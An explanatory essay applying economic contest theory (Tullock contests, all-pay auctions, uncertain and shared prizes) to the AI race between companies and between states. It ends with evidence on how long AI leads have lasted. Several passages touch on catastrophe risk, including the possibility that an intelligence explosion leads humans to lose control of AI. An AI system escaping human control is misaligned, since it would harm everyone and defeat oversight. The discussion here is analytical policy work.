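# Do Static Contest Models Fit AI Rivalry? Uncertain Prizes, Catastrophe Risk and Unknown Technologies

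## What a contest model assumes and how it is solved

A contest is a game in which rivals put in effort they cannot recover to raise their chance of winning a prize. Examples include election campaigns, lawsuits, lobbying, wars and patent races. *An Introduction to Contests*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Beviá and Corchón, distinguishes contests from ordinary trade because buyers and sellers exchange property rights, while contestants fight over who gets them. The modern literature began with the economist Gordon Tullock, who argued in 1967 that other economists underestimated the cost of monopolies because they ignored what firms spend to become monopolists. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, faced 600 lawsuits in securing his telephone patent. In 1980 Tullock proposed a formula for the chance of winning that is now standard.

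Economists now apply such models to companies and states that compete over advanced AI. Often the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that could do practically any intellectual task as well as a person. The comparison is natural because a developer cannot recover the money, computing power and staff time it spends if a rival gets there first, and many people expect the winner to profit, perhaps enough to dominate everyone else. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) likens the situation to 1942, when the American and German bomb projects both had reason to think that a working nuclear weapon would bring a decisive advantage in the war, while leading physicists on both sides worried that an explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere.

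The corresponding worry about AI is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In Polborn's model, developers compete by loosening the restraints on their technology, which makes it stronger and also more dangerous. So effort in an AI contest can include giving up safety for speed, as well as spending money or using chips.

### The parts of the model

According to Corchón's survey *The theory of contests*, a contest model has to specify the rivals, the efforts open to them, the cost of each effort, the prize, and the contest success function, the formula that turns all the rivals' efforts into each one's chance of winning.

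Call the effort of rival 1 x₁ and the value of the prize V, both in the same units, say billions of dollars. If p₁ is rival 1's chance of winning, its expected payoff is

U₁ = p₁V − x₁

The effort x₁ is not multiplied by the probability of winning, because rival 1 expends it whether it wins or loses. The formula also treats the rival as risk-neutral, so an even chance of winning 100 is worth as much to it as a certain 50. The same formula applies when the rivals divide the prize, with p₁ as rival 1's share.

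Solving the model means finding its Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no rival can gain by changing only its own choice. In contests, the equilibrium is usually bad for every rival.

### The ratio form and its solution

Tullock's formula for two rivals is

p₁ = x₁^r / (x₁^r + x₂^r)

and each has a chance of one half if neither spends anything. Only the ratio of the efforts matters here, so 20 against 10 gives the same odds as 200 against 100. (The main alternative, the difference form, depends on the gap between efforts instead.) Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in a review of contest success functions, sort the ways of deriving them into four types and find that the ratio form can come out of all four, which is one reason to start with it.

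The exponent r, called the decisiveness of the contest, determines how strongly a lead in effort raises the chance of winning. Suppose rival 1 puts in 20 units of effort and rival 2 puts in 10. Rival 1 then wins about 59% of the time with r = 0.5, 67% with r = 1, 80% with r = 2 and 99.9% with r = 10. As r approaches zero, each rival's chance of winning approaches 50%, regardless of effort.

Now the solution. Rival 1 should keep adding effort as long as one more unit, which costs 1, brings in more than 1. The gain from a little more effort is V times the rate at which p₁ rises, and differentiating the formula gives that rate:

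dp₁/dx₁ = r x₁^(r−1) x₂^r / (x₁^r + x₂^r)²

Rival 1 therefore stops where

V r x₁^(r−1) x₂^r / (x₁^r + x₂^r)² = 1

Rival 2 faces the same condition with the subscripts swapped. Multiply rival 1's condition by x₁ and rival 2's by x₂. The left-hand sides are then identical, both equal to rV x₁^r x₂^r / (x₁^r + x₂^r)², while the right-hand sides are x₁ and x₂. So the two efforts must be equal. Write x for both. The numerator becomes rV x^(2r), the denominator becomes (2x^r)² = 4x^(2r), the powers of x cancel, and what remains is

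x = rV/4

For a prize of 100 this gives:

| Decisiveness r | Effort of each rival | Total effort | Share of the prize spent | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 25% | 37.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 100% | 0 |

The r = 1 row can be checked by hand. Suppose rival 2 spends 25. If rival 1 also spends 25, its expected payoff is 50 − 25 = 25. If rival 1 cuts its spending to 10, its chance of winning falls to 10/35 and its payoff to 18.6. Spending 50 raises its chance to two thirds but lowers its payoff to 16.7. Neither change helps, and the same holds for rival 2.

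Both rivals would nevertheless be better off if both spent less. If each spent 5 instead of 25, their chances would still be even, and each one's expected payoff would rise from 25 to 45. But if rival 2 spent only 5, rival 1's best reply would be about 17.4, for an expected payoff of about 60. Each rival would therefore have a reason to break an agreement to hold back. Corchón points out more generally that everyone would gain from abolishing a symmetric contest, since in equilibrium each contestant spends only to keep the chance it would have had anyway.

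### Dissipation

The fourth column of the table shows dissipation, the share of the prize's value that the rivals together spend competing for it. With two equal rivals it is r/2, whatever the size of the prize. If V doubles to 200, each rival doubles its effort and the share stays the same. This holds in the classic model, where cost rises in proportion to effort, but it can fail in other models. In *Success functions in large contests* (2024), where cost rises with the square of effort and random noise affects each contestant's performance, the share grows with the prize.

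Adding rivals also increases dissipation, although each rival spends less. Corchón gives the equilibrium effort of each of n equal rivals as r(n−1)V/n². With V = 100 and r = 1, going from five rivals to twenty lowers each rival's spending from 16 to 4.75 and raises the total from 80 to 95.

Tullock regarded this spending as waste, since a fight over a monopoly creates nothing. Corchón argues that a planner who cared only about social welfare would stop such a fight, but might well subsidise a research contest whose effort produces something useful. Whether high dissipation in an AI contest is wasteful therefore depends on what the effort consists of. Research spending may produce something of value, while giving up safety for speed is a different kind of loss.

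Rivals tend to spend less in total when they are unequal. Suppose rival 1 still values the prize at 100 but rival 2 values it at only 60, with r = 1. Corchón's formulas give efforts of about 23.4 and 14.1, and rival 1 wins 62.5% of the time. Together they spend 37.5, compared with 50 when both valued the prize at 100. The same example can represent a difference in ability, because needing more money for the same result has the same effect as valuing the prize less.

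### When a small lead decides everything

The formula x = rV/4 works only up to r = 2. With r = 3 and V = 100, it gives an effort of 75 for each rival, so together they spend 150 on a prize of 100 and each expects to lose 25. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, explain why this is not an equilibrium, although some early writers took it as a prediction that rivals would overspend. A rival that expects to lose 25 does better by spending nothing. Once it drops out, the other rival wants to cut its own effort to almost nothing, which gives the first a reason to come back in, so no pair of fixed efforts is stable.

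In the remaining equilibrium, each rival picks its effort at random, with probabilities that leave the other unable to do better. Baye and his co-authors work out a small case by hand, with a prize of 3, r = 3, and efforts in whole units. Each rival spends 0 with probability 1/7, 1 with probability 3/7, and 2 with probability 3/7. Against an opponent who behaves this way, all three efforts bring the same expected payoff, 3/14, so neither rival gains by favouring one of them. Together the rivals spend about 2.6 on average, or 86% of the prize, whereas the misapplied formula gives 150%.

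Baye and colleagues prove that expected total spending in the two-player game never exceeds the prize, however large r is. When rivals can spend any amount instead of only whole units, dissipation rises with r until it reaches 100% of the prize at r = 2, and it stays there for larger r. The later paper *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* notes that with n > 2 rivals the formula breaks down at a lower value, r = n/(n−1), which is 1.5 for three rivals.

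As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins the prize and all bidders forfeit their bids. Economists have used it to model lobbying, election campaigns and research races. Fixed efforts are again unstable, because a rival can slightly outbid any bid below the prize's value, V. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, show that two equal rivals have exactly one equilibrium, in which each draws its bid uniformly at random between 0 and V.

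With V = 100, a bid of 30 beats the opponent 30% of the time, so it wins 30 on average and costs 30. A bid of 80 wins 80 on average and costs 80. Every bid up to 100 breaks even on average, and each rival bids 50 on average, so the expected total is 100. The total varies from play to play, though, and exceeds the value of the prize half the time. With three or more equal rivals there are infinitely many equilibria, but Baye and colleagues find that the expected total is V in all of them.

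An advantage matters more here than in the gentler contest. Suppose, as before, that rival 1 values the prize at 100 and rival 2 values it at 60. Rival 1 now spreads its bids evenly between 0 and 60. Rival 2 stays out 40% of the time and otherwise bids the same way. The stronger rival expects a payoff of 40 and the weaker one expects zero. Their total spending averages 48, less than half of what two rivals who both valued the prize at 100 would spend.

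### What the solution takes for granted

All these results depend on the payoff U₁ = p₁V − x₁, on the rule that sets p₁, and on what the rivals know when they choose. Each of the following assumptions is open to doubt for AI.

- The prize is known. Each rival knows what winning is worth to itself and to the other before it spends anything. Nobody has yet owned an AGI, so any figure for V is a guess.
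- One rival takes all of it. This is a winner-take-all prize structure, and *An Introduction to Contests* describes the basic model as one in which the second prize happens to be zero. Plenty of real contests pay the runner-up.
- The winner lives to enjoy the prize. Nothing in the formula allows effort to destroy the thing it is meant to win, or the people who win it. Polborn departs from the standard contest at exactly this point, since effort in his model also changes the probability of a catastrophe that harms every rival; he knows of no earlier contest paper with that feature.
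- The contest success function is known. Both rivals know that chances follow the ratio form, and they know r. The difference between r = 1 and r = 2 was the difference between spending half of the prize and spending all of it.
- Any sabotage technology is known. In the simplest version effort only improves one's own performance. Corchón points out that effort can also stand for sabotage, spending that lowers a rival's performance, and a model that includes it must then state how much damage a given outlay does.
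- Everyone chooses once, at the same time, without seeing the others' choices, which is what makes the model static. With two rivals in the ratio form the order of moves may matter little, since *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) reports that moving in turn leads to the same outcome as moving together, but AI developers make many choices over years and watch each other while they do it.

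## When the value of the prize is unknown

Any value put on AGI is a guess, and how much this matters depends on what the rivals are ignorant of.

- The prize may be worth the same to whoever wins it, while nobody knows how much, like an oil field before anyone has drilled.
- The prize may be worth more to one rival than to another.
- One rival may know more than the other about a prize that is worth the same to both. A laboratory that has tested its own unreleased systems might be in this position.
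- Nobody may be able to say what the prize consists of. It could be profit, military power, or safety from a rival's dominance.

Contest theory can handle uncertainty, disagreement and private information. It has much less to offer when nobody can define the prize.

### Equal ignorance and risk aversion

Suppose the prize will turn out to be worth either 40 or 160, with equal chances, and neither rival knows which. Rival 1's expected payoff is 40p₁ − x₁ in one case and 160p₁ − x₁ in the other. The average is

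U₁ = 100p₁ − x₁

which is also the payoff from a prize that is certain to be worth 100. With r = 1, each rival therefore spends 25, as before. Any other spread of values with the same average has the same effect, even a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 and otherwise nothing. If both rivals learn the true value before they choose, they spend 10 each on a prize of 40 and 40 each on a prize of 160, which again averages 25.

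So great uncertainty about the value of AGI is no objection to a contest model of AI. The expected value replaces V, provided that the rivals agree on the odds and are risk-neutral.

Risk-averse rivals prefer a certain 100 to an even chance of 40 or 160. In *Risky Rents*, Guigou, Lovat and Treich (2016) proved that when equal rivals divide a prize of uncertain value, risk-averse rivals spend less than they would on a certain prize with the same average value, and that greater risk aversion lowers spending further. More effort increases a rival's share of the prize, which brings in the most money when the prize is large and the rival needs it least.

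For example, let both rivals have the utility function u(w) = −exp(−0.01w), where w is what they end up with. Such a rival would accept a sure 38 in place of an even chance of 100 or nothing. With the prize of 40 or 160, the formula of Guigou and colleagues gives each rival an effort of 20.6 instead of 25. They found that making the prize riskier usually lowers effort further, though very cautious rivals may raise theirs, since risk also makes them value additional income more.

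It is less clear what happens when one winner takes the whole prize, because more effort makes losing less likely but leaves the loser worse off. Skaperdas and Gan (1995), in *Risk Aversion in Contests*, found that, in general, the more timid of two rivals may or may not have the better chance of winning. Under limited liability, which caps the loser's losses, the more timid rival always has the better chance.

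To see why, suppose two companies go bankrupt if they lose and leave their bills to their creditors. The owners pay for their effort only if they win, so spending more gives them a better chance of a smaller gain, a trade that appeals to cautious owners. With a prize of 100 and r = 1, each company spends about 33 if its owners are risk-neutral and 50 if their utility is the square root of their gain. An AI start-up that spends its investors' money is closer to this case than a government is, so caution might reduce a government's spending but increase a company's.

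### Rivals who value the prize differently

Now let the rivals value the prize differently, as in the earlier example of 100 against 60, with each knowing both values. With r = 1, the rivals stop adding effort where

V₁x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)² = 1 and V₂x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)² = 1

Dividing one condition by the other gives x₁/x₂ = V₁/V₂, so the rivals spend in proportion to their valuations. Substituting this back gives

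x_i = V_i² V_j / (V₁ + V₂)²

where i is either rival and j is the other.

| Value to rival 1 | Value to rival 2 | Effort of rival 1 | Effort of rival 2 | Total effort | Rival 1's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 300 | 18.75 | 56.25 | 75 | 25% |
| 300 | 300 | 75 | 75 | 150 | 50% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 99.98 | 99.99 | 0.01% |

The two efforts sum to V₁V₂ / (V₁ + V₂), which is always below the smaller of the two valuations, so total spending is high only if both rivals value the prize highly. In the last row, rival 2 values the prize at a million but spends less than 100, because that is enough to make rival 1 nearly give up.

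It also matters whether the rivals value the prize correctly. Suppose both believe it is worth 300 when it is really worth 100. Each spends 75 for an even chance of winning, which is worth only 50, and together they spend 150% of the prize's true value. Baye and colleagues proved that spending cannot exceed the prize on average, but their proof assumes that the rivals know its value.

Rivals do better when they both underestimate the prize by the same amount. If the prize is worth 300 and both believe it is worth 100, each spends 25 and gains 125 on average, whereas correct beliefs would have left each with 75. This counts only the rivals' own gains. If their effort also benefits others, underestimating the prize reduces that benefit.

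Suppose only rival 2 makes the mistake. The prize is worth 100, rival 1 knows it, rival 2 thinks it is worth 300, and each knows the other's estimate but sticks to its own. The second row of the table gives their efforts. Rival 1's true expected gain is 6.25 and rival 2's is 18.75, compared with 25 each if both had been right. The mistake lowers both rivals' gains, and it lowers the better-informed rival's more because its opponent puts in too much effort.

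### When one rival knows more

In that example the overconfident rival ignored what the other believed. A more careful rival would realise that the other knows something, even if it couldn't find out what. *Information in conflicts* (Wärneryd, 2003) analyses the case where one rival knows the value of a common prize and the other knows only the odds of each possible value. It finds that in the ratio form with r = 1 the rivals spend less than if both knew the value or neither did. It also gives conditions under which the uninformed rival is more likely to win.

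Return to the prize of 40 or 160, and let rival 1 know which it is. Rival 2 must choose one effort for both cases. The equilibrium is:

- Rival 2 spends 22.5.
- If the prize is worth 40, rival 1 spends 7.5 and wins 25% of the time.
- If the prize is worth 160, rival 1 spends 37.5 and wins 62.5% of the time.

On average the two spend 45 in total, compared with 50 when they are equally informed. Rival 2 wins 56.25% of the time, but mostly when the prize is small. Its expected gain is 22.5, while rival 1's is 32.5. Each would expect 25 with equal information, so rival 1 benefits from knowing the prize's value even though this makes it win less often.

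On this account, if one AI developer knows much better than others what AGI would be worth, the contest is slightly less wasteful, and the developer's chance of winning is a poor measure of how well it is doing. But the result depends on the contest success function. Wärneryd (2013), in *Common-value contests with asymmetric information*, showed that the informed and uninformed rivals win equally often when the higher effort always wins, as in the all-pay auction.

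Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2015), in *Information sharing in contests*, found that a firm deciding on its own always does better to keep its information private, whether or not the prize is worth the same to all firms. When firms' valuations are independent, an industry-wide agreement to share information can arise, and expected effort is then lower. So even if AI developers would benefit from a common view of the prize, they may not reach one without an agreement.

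All these results assume that rivals reason correctly about what others know. *Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests* reports laboratory experiments that give some reason to doubt this. In contests that the highest spender always won, participants spent more on average than the equilibrium predicts. When the prize had a component worth the same to everyone, they often spent more than the prize's expected value to a winner, so their expected payoff was negative. Rivals developing AGI may well make the same mistake, since they have to estimate odds that the participants were given.

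### A prize that grows with effort

So far the rivals' effort has affected who gets the prize but not what it is worth. In research, each developer's work may also make the eventual technology more valuable, whoever owns it. Chung (1996), in *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts*, asked whether this makes competitive spending worthwhile.

Each rival ignores the harm its effort does to the others' chances, which pushes it to spend too much. It also ignores the benefit its effort brings to the others when they win, which pushes it to spend too little. Chung proved that with r = 1 the first effect is always stronger, as long as the prize grows more and more slowly as effort increases.

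In his example, a total effort of E produces a prize worth 2√E. The surplus, which is the prize minus the effort, is largest at E = 1, where the prize is worth 2 and the surplus is 1. Two rivals exert a total effort of 2.25, which raises the prize to 3 but reduces the surplus to 0.75. With five rivals the surplus falls to 0.36, and with very many it approaches zero. Rivals cannot stay at the optimum because a small increase in effort barely changes the surplus but gives whoever makes it a better chance of winning that surplus.

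The result reverses when effort has little influence on who wins. In the same example, rivals spend too little if r is below 0.5. With r = 0.25, two rivals spend only about 0.56 in total, because neither can do much to improve its own chance of winning and each benefits from the other's work.

So an AI race may not produce the right amount of AI research, even though that research is productive. But Chung's surplus counts only the prize and the rivals' effort, so it leaves out any harm to the public and any benefit beyond the value of the prize. His proof also requires diminishing returns, and some people expect increasing returns in AI, at least for a time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the hypothesis of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. If the prize grew faster than effort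 for long enough, Chung's comparison between competitive and optimal spending would no longer apply.

### What the rivals say they are competing for

Statements by governments and companies do not settle what the prize is. Two American examples stress winning without specifying what the winner gains. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report, calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win. A year later Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a line that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes from a September newspaper report.

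Politicians in both American parties want to beat China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a May 2025 Senate hearing at which Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both said they wanted to win against China. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for regulation that would not slow American companies.

The laboratories' leaders also cite a political aim. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in August 2026 that it was important to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals.

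China's government does not appear to describe its aims in the same way. Rendall and colleagues find that, at least in public, China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that Chinese discussion of superintelligence was beginning. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of a 1 trillion yuan investment and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. Heavy investment and secrecy would fit a race to AGI, but also an ordinary wish for economic growth and protection from espionage.

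Some of these aims can go into a single V. In particular, a rival may care about winning mainly because it fears what happens if the other side wins. Let W be the gain from winning and L the loss from a rival's victory. Then

U₁ = p₁W − (1 − p₁)L − x₁ = p₁(W + L) − L − x₁

A rival that gains W by winning and loses L by losing behaves as if the prize were worth W + L. With W = 100 and L = 200, each of two equal rivals spends 75, as they would for a prize of 300. Each has an expected payoff of −125, whereas rivals competing for a gain of 300, with no penalty for losing, would each expect 75. An observer who saw only their spending could not tell these cases apart, but the rivals in the first case have far more to gain from an agreement that neither will dominate the other.

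How large W and L are depends on whether AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing and find that it assumes AGI would do so. They doubt that winning would bring complete domination and argue that without it there would be no race in the strict sense, because a race needs a finishing line. Countries also compete for a higher national income, but nobody can win that competition permanently. If AI is similar, the loser may be able to catch up, which reduces both the gain from winning and the fear of losing.

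### An "almost infinite" prize

Suppose, on the other hand, that the advantage really would be decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay on AI reportedly influenced Washington, wrote that the free world's survival was at stake. Treating the prize as almost infinitely valuable, by putting a very large V into the model, removes most of the model's content.

Real rivals have limited budgets. Suppose each can raise at most 100. With r = 1, each wants to spend V/4, so both reach the limit once V exceeds 400 and spend the same amount whether V is 500 or 5 million. If one has a budget of 100 and the other a budget of 50, both spend everything once V exceeds 450, and the richer one wins two thirds of the time however much larger V becomes. Budgets, not the prize, then determine both the spending and the odds, and an observer can infer from the spending only that V is above some minimum.

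An infinite V is a worse problem, because a 10% chance of winning the prize would be worth as much as a 90% chance. Any amount of spending that gives some chance of winning would then be as good as any other. For the same reason, the rival would accept any risk of catastrophe short of certainty. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials might come close to this in practice, tolerating a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they regarded falling behind a rival as unacceptable.

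A defender of the very large prize can reply that people sometimes treat a threat as outweighing everything else, as in a war for national survival. If so, a useful model has to explain the size of the rivals' budgets. Investors and legislatures set those budgets, so the explanation must include what they believe about the prize and who persuades them of it.

### Is the race partly rhetoric?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who writes on AI governance, argues in a 2026 chapter, *The most dangerous fiction*, that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). A passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* similarly describes the actual race to AGI as one among mostly American companies, and notes that many who warn of a Chinese victory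 stand to benefit from investment and looser regulation.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes the related argument that picturing AGI as a tool of global dominance helps justify projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure plan that Trump endorsed. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

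American policy partly supports this view. The government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. The policy is also hard to reconcile with a belief that the prize is almost infinite, since a government that believed this would not let its rival buy the means of winning it.

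A claim can be true even if it benefits the person making it, however, and Rendall and colleagues accept that some of those who speak of a race probably believe in it. In a contest model, a rival that wrongly believes the prize is worth 300 spends as much as one that is right. Even if the contest between states were entirely invented, the one between American companies would remain.

Talk of a race can also help start one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. Suppose two rival states value the prize differently, rival 1 at 100 and rival 2 at 300. They spend 75 in total, and rival 2's expected gain is 168.75. If rival 2's talk of a decisive victory persuades rival 1 that the prize is worth 300, total spending doubles to 150 and rival 2's expected gain falls to 75.

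## Whether the winner takes everything

In most of the examples so far, the loser received nothing. Real contests often leave the loser with something, and a contest for lasting dominance could leave it worse off than if nobody had competed. Let w be the payoff for winning and l the payoff for losing, where l may be positive, zero or negative. Rival 1's expected payoff is then

U₁ = p₁w + (1 − p₁)l − x₁ = l + p₁(w − l) − x₁

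As in the earlier case of a rival that fears the other side's victory, rival 1 behaves as if the prize were the gap between winning and losing, w − l. With two equal rivals and r = 1, each therefore spends

x = (w − l)/4

and has an expected payoff of l + (w − l)/4.

| Winner gets | Loser gets | Gap | Effort of each rival | Total effort | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
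| 60 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 45 |
| 100 | −100 | 200 | 50 | 100 | −50 |

The rivals in the second row divide the same 100 as those in the first but spend a fifth as much. This row would fit a market where the runner-up sells a slightly worse product to slightly fewer customers.

In the third row the winner subjugates the loser. Each rival spends 50 and expects to end up 50 worse off than if there had been no contest. Neither gains by dropping out, because a rival that spends nothing while the other spends 50 is certain to lose and gets −100.

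In the formula, spending depends on how much better it is to win than to come second, not on the technology's total value. If AGI made the winner and the loser each richer by another 1,000, both would spend exactly what they spend now. So expecting AGI to be enormously valuable is not by itself a reason to expect an intense race.

### Benefits that spill over to the loser

In a research contest, some of what the winner learns reaches the loser. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that staff still move between leading laboratories and countries, and that many developers publish their models for others to use.

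Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010), in *A generalized Tullock contest*, analysed contests where each rival's payoff also depends on the other's effort. Suppose the loser gains b for every unit the winner spent, while the winner gains a for every unit the loser spent. With a prize of 100 for winning and r = 1, their formula gives

x = 100/(4 − a + b)

If b = 1 and a = 0, each rival spends 20 instead of 25. The loser gets back 20, which reduces the gap between winning and losing to 80, and each rival spends a quarter of that gap. Each rival's expected payoff rises from 25 to 40. If a and b are equal, the spillovers cancel out and effort returns to 25. If only the winner benefits, with a = 1 and b = 0, effort rises to about 33. Leaked research therefore reduces effort only if it helps the loser more than the winner.

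*Multiple Equilibria in Tullock Contests* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2011) shows that identical rivals can spend unequal amounts when spillovers are very large, specifically when b exceeds a by more than 4. With a = 1 and b = 6, both rivals spend about 11 in one equilibrium, while in two others one spends 14.5 and the other 5.5. The low spender wins 28% of the time but expects a payoff of 89, against 71 for the high spender, because most of its payoff comes from the other's spending. The paper compares this to research in countries that do not protect intellectual property. AI developers do copy each other, but they would probably not spend so much if copying were this profitable.

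Differences in ability can also weaken the link between the prize gap and effort. Baranski and Goel (2024) found in *The effect of competition in contests* that making prizes more unequal may encourage or deter effort, depending on how likely efficient rivals are relative to inefficient ones. A winner-take-all contest still draws the most effort from a fixed prize budget when costs rise in proportion to effort or more slowly.

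### The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

Whether AI is closer to the 60 and 40 case or to the 100 and −100 case depends largely on whether AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage. The argument that it would has three premises:

- A small lead in AI grows, because the leader's systems speed up its research.
- The larger lead turns into military or economic dominance.
- Rivals cannot catch up by copying or stealing the leader's work.

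Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise objections to all three, though they call none of them conclusive.

Whether a small lead grows depends on how strongly gains in AI capability speed up further AI research. Let A be the capability of a developer's best system, and suppose this system does the research on its successor, so that A grows at a rate of A^s per period. The leader starts at A = 1.1 and the follower at A = 1.

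- With s = 0.5, the leader is only 1.6% ahead after ten periods.
- With s = 1, it stays 10% ahead.
- With s = 2, after nine tenths of a period the leader has reached 110 and the follower 10.

In all three cases the follower reaches any given level about a tenth of a period after the leader, but with s = 2 the leader can do far more during that delay.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to expect a low s. They cite Brundage and Werner, who argue that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. A follower can also train its system on the answers of the leader's system, a technique known as distillation. But AI systems might find more efficient ways to train their successors, and those gains need not diminish as fast as the gains from computing power and data. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave the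 question open.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also ask how large a lead has to be to bring dominance. If levels of AI capability are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, advocates of racing seem to imagine a level whose owner can dominate everyone below it, including a rival one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it plausible that dominance depends on distance, so that a developer at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. An advocate can reply that with a high s, a short delay could separate the two by fifteen levels. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an intelligence explosion might do this, but answer that it would also make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country or company would hold the advantage.

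It is also uncertain whether a technical lead would bring dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, who drew on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. Military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast AI could help manufacture them. A leader would also have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI could help locate nuclear submarines and missiles, making a disarming first strike more feasible. A country could then gain dominance without building a larger army.

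A rival could copy a model by stealing its weights, the numbers that training produces. On the five-level scale that security specialists use, only the highest level would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three and doubt that they could reach level four or five in a few months. A rival about to fall behind could also resort to sabotage or a military strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI may help defenders more than attackers, and that a thief needs the skill to run and improve the stolen model.

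They express the dispute as a table of payoffs. In the version they attribute to advocates of racing, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is better whatever the other side does. They then lower the payoff of mutual racing to 1 because of catastrophic risks, and the payoff of racing alone to 3 because domination is doubtful. Now a side gains nothing by racing if the other holds back, so both holding back is an equilibrium.

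But that equilibrium is fragile. Racing does as well as restraint if the other side holds back and better if the other side races (1 against 0), so a side with any doubt about the other would race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that restraint makes the other side less likely to race. They also warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, but this problem comes from their order.

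### What has happened to leads so far

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had the highest score for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median leading model held first place for about seven weeks, and the longest lead since GPT-4's, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. A company can overtake its own model, so a company's lead may last longer than a model's.

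The lead has not passed between countries as it has between companies. Epoch AI finds that American developers built every model at the frontier of the index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Leads therefore seem brief if the contest is between companies, but if it is between the United States and China, the United States has led throughout this period and China has stayed fairly close behind.

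Open-weight models offer another measure of how quickly a lead spreads, because anyone with suitable hardware can run their published weights. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier measured the gap at three months and 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

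These tests may miss part of the difference. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, cites a lag of roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It cautions that the index tests coding with simple standard tools, while developers train their models to work inside more complex software such as Claude Code.

Revenue also helps show how much the runner-up gets. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. OpenAI's early year in the lead evidently did not shut Anthropic out of the market. Cloutier and colleagues also judge that two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and other tasks that earned Anthropic this revenue.

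Customers may still pay a great deal for a small lead, or for things other than the model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability, and would have to keep improving its models or offer better services around them. A company that earns money by staying slightly ahead has to keep spending. A runner-up with large sales but larger costs could also have a low l.

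### Can past sharing rule out a decisive final step?

This evidence counts against the claim that any lead in AI quickly becomes permanent. Leads have lasted weeks, several companies have sold similar products at once, and followers have had access to nearly the same capability within months. It is weaker evidence about a later, decisive step, for three reasons.

A steady lag does not rule out compounding leads. In the example above, the follower stayed a tenth of a period behind whether the leader ended up 1.6% ahead or eleven times as capable. Four months currently correspond to 8 points on Epoch's index. If AI began to speed up its own development, the same four months might correspond to a much larger gap. A widening capability gap would be better evidence of compounding, but the change from 7 points to 8 is too small to settle the question.

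A decisive step would happen only once. Until then, every lead on record will have been overcome, so past leads don't show whether a later one will last.

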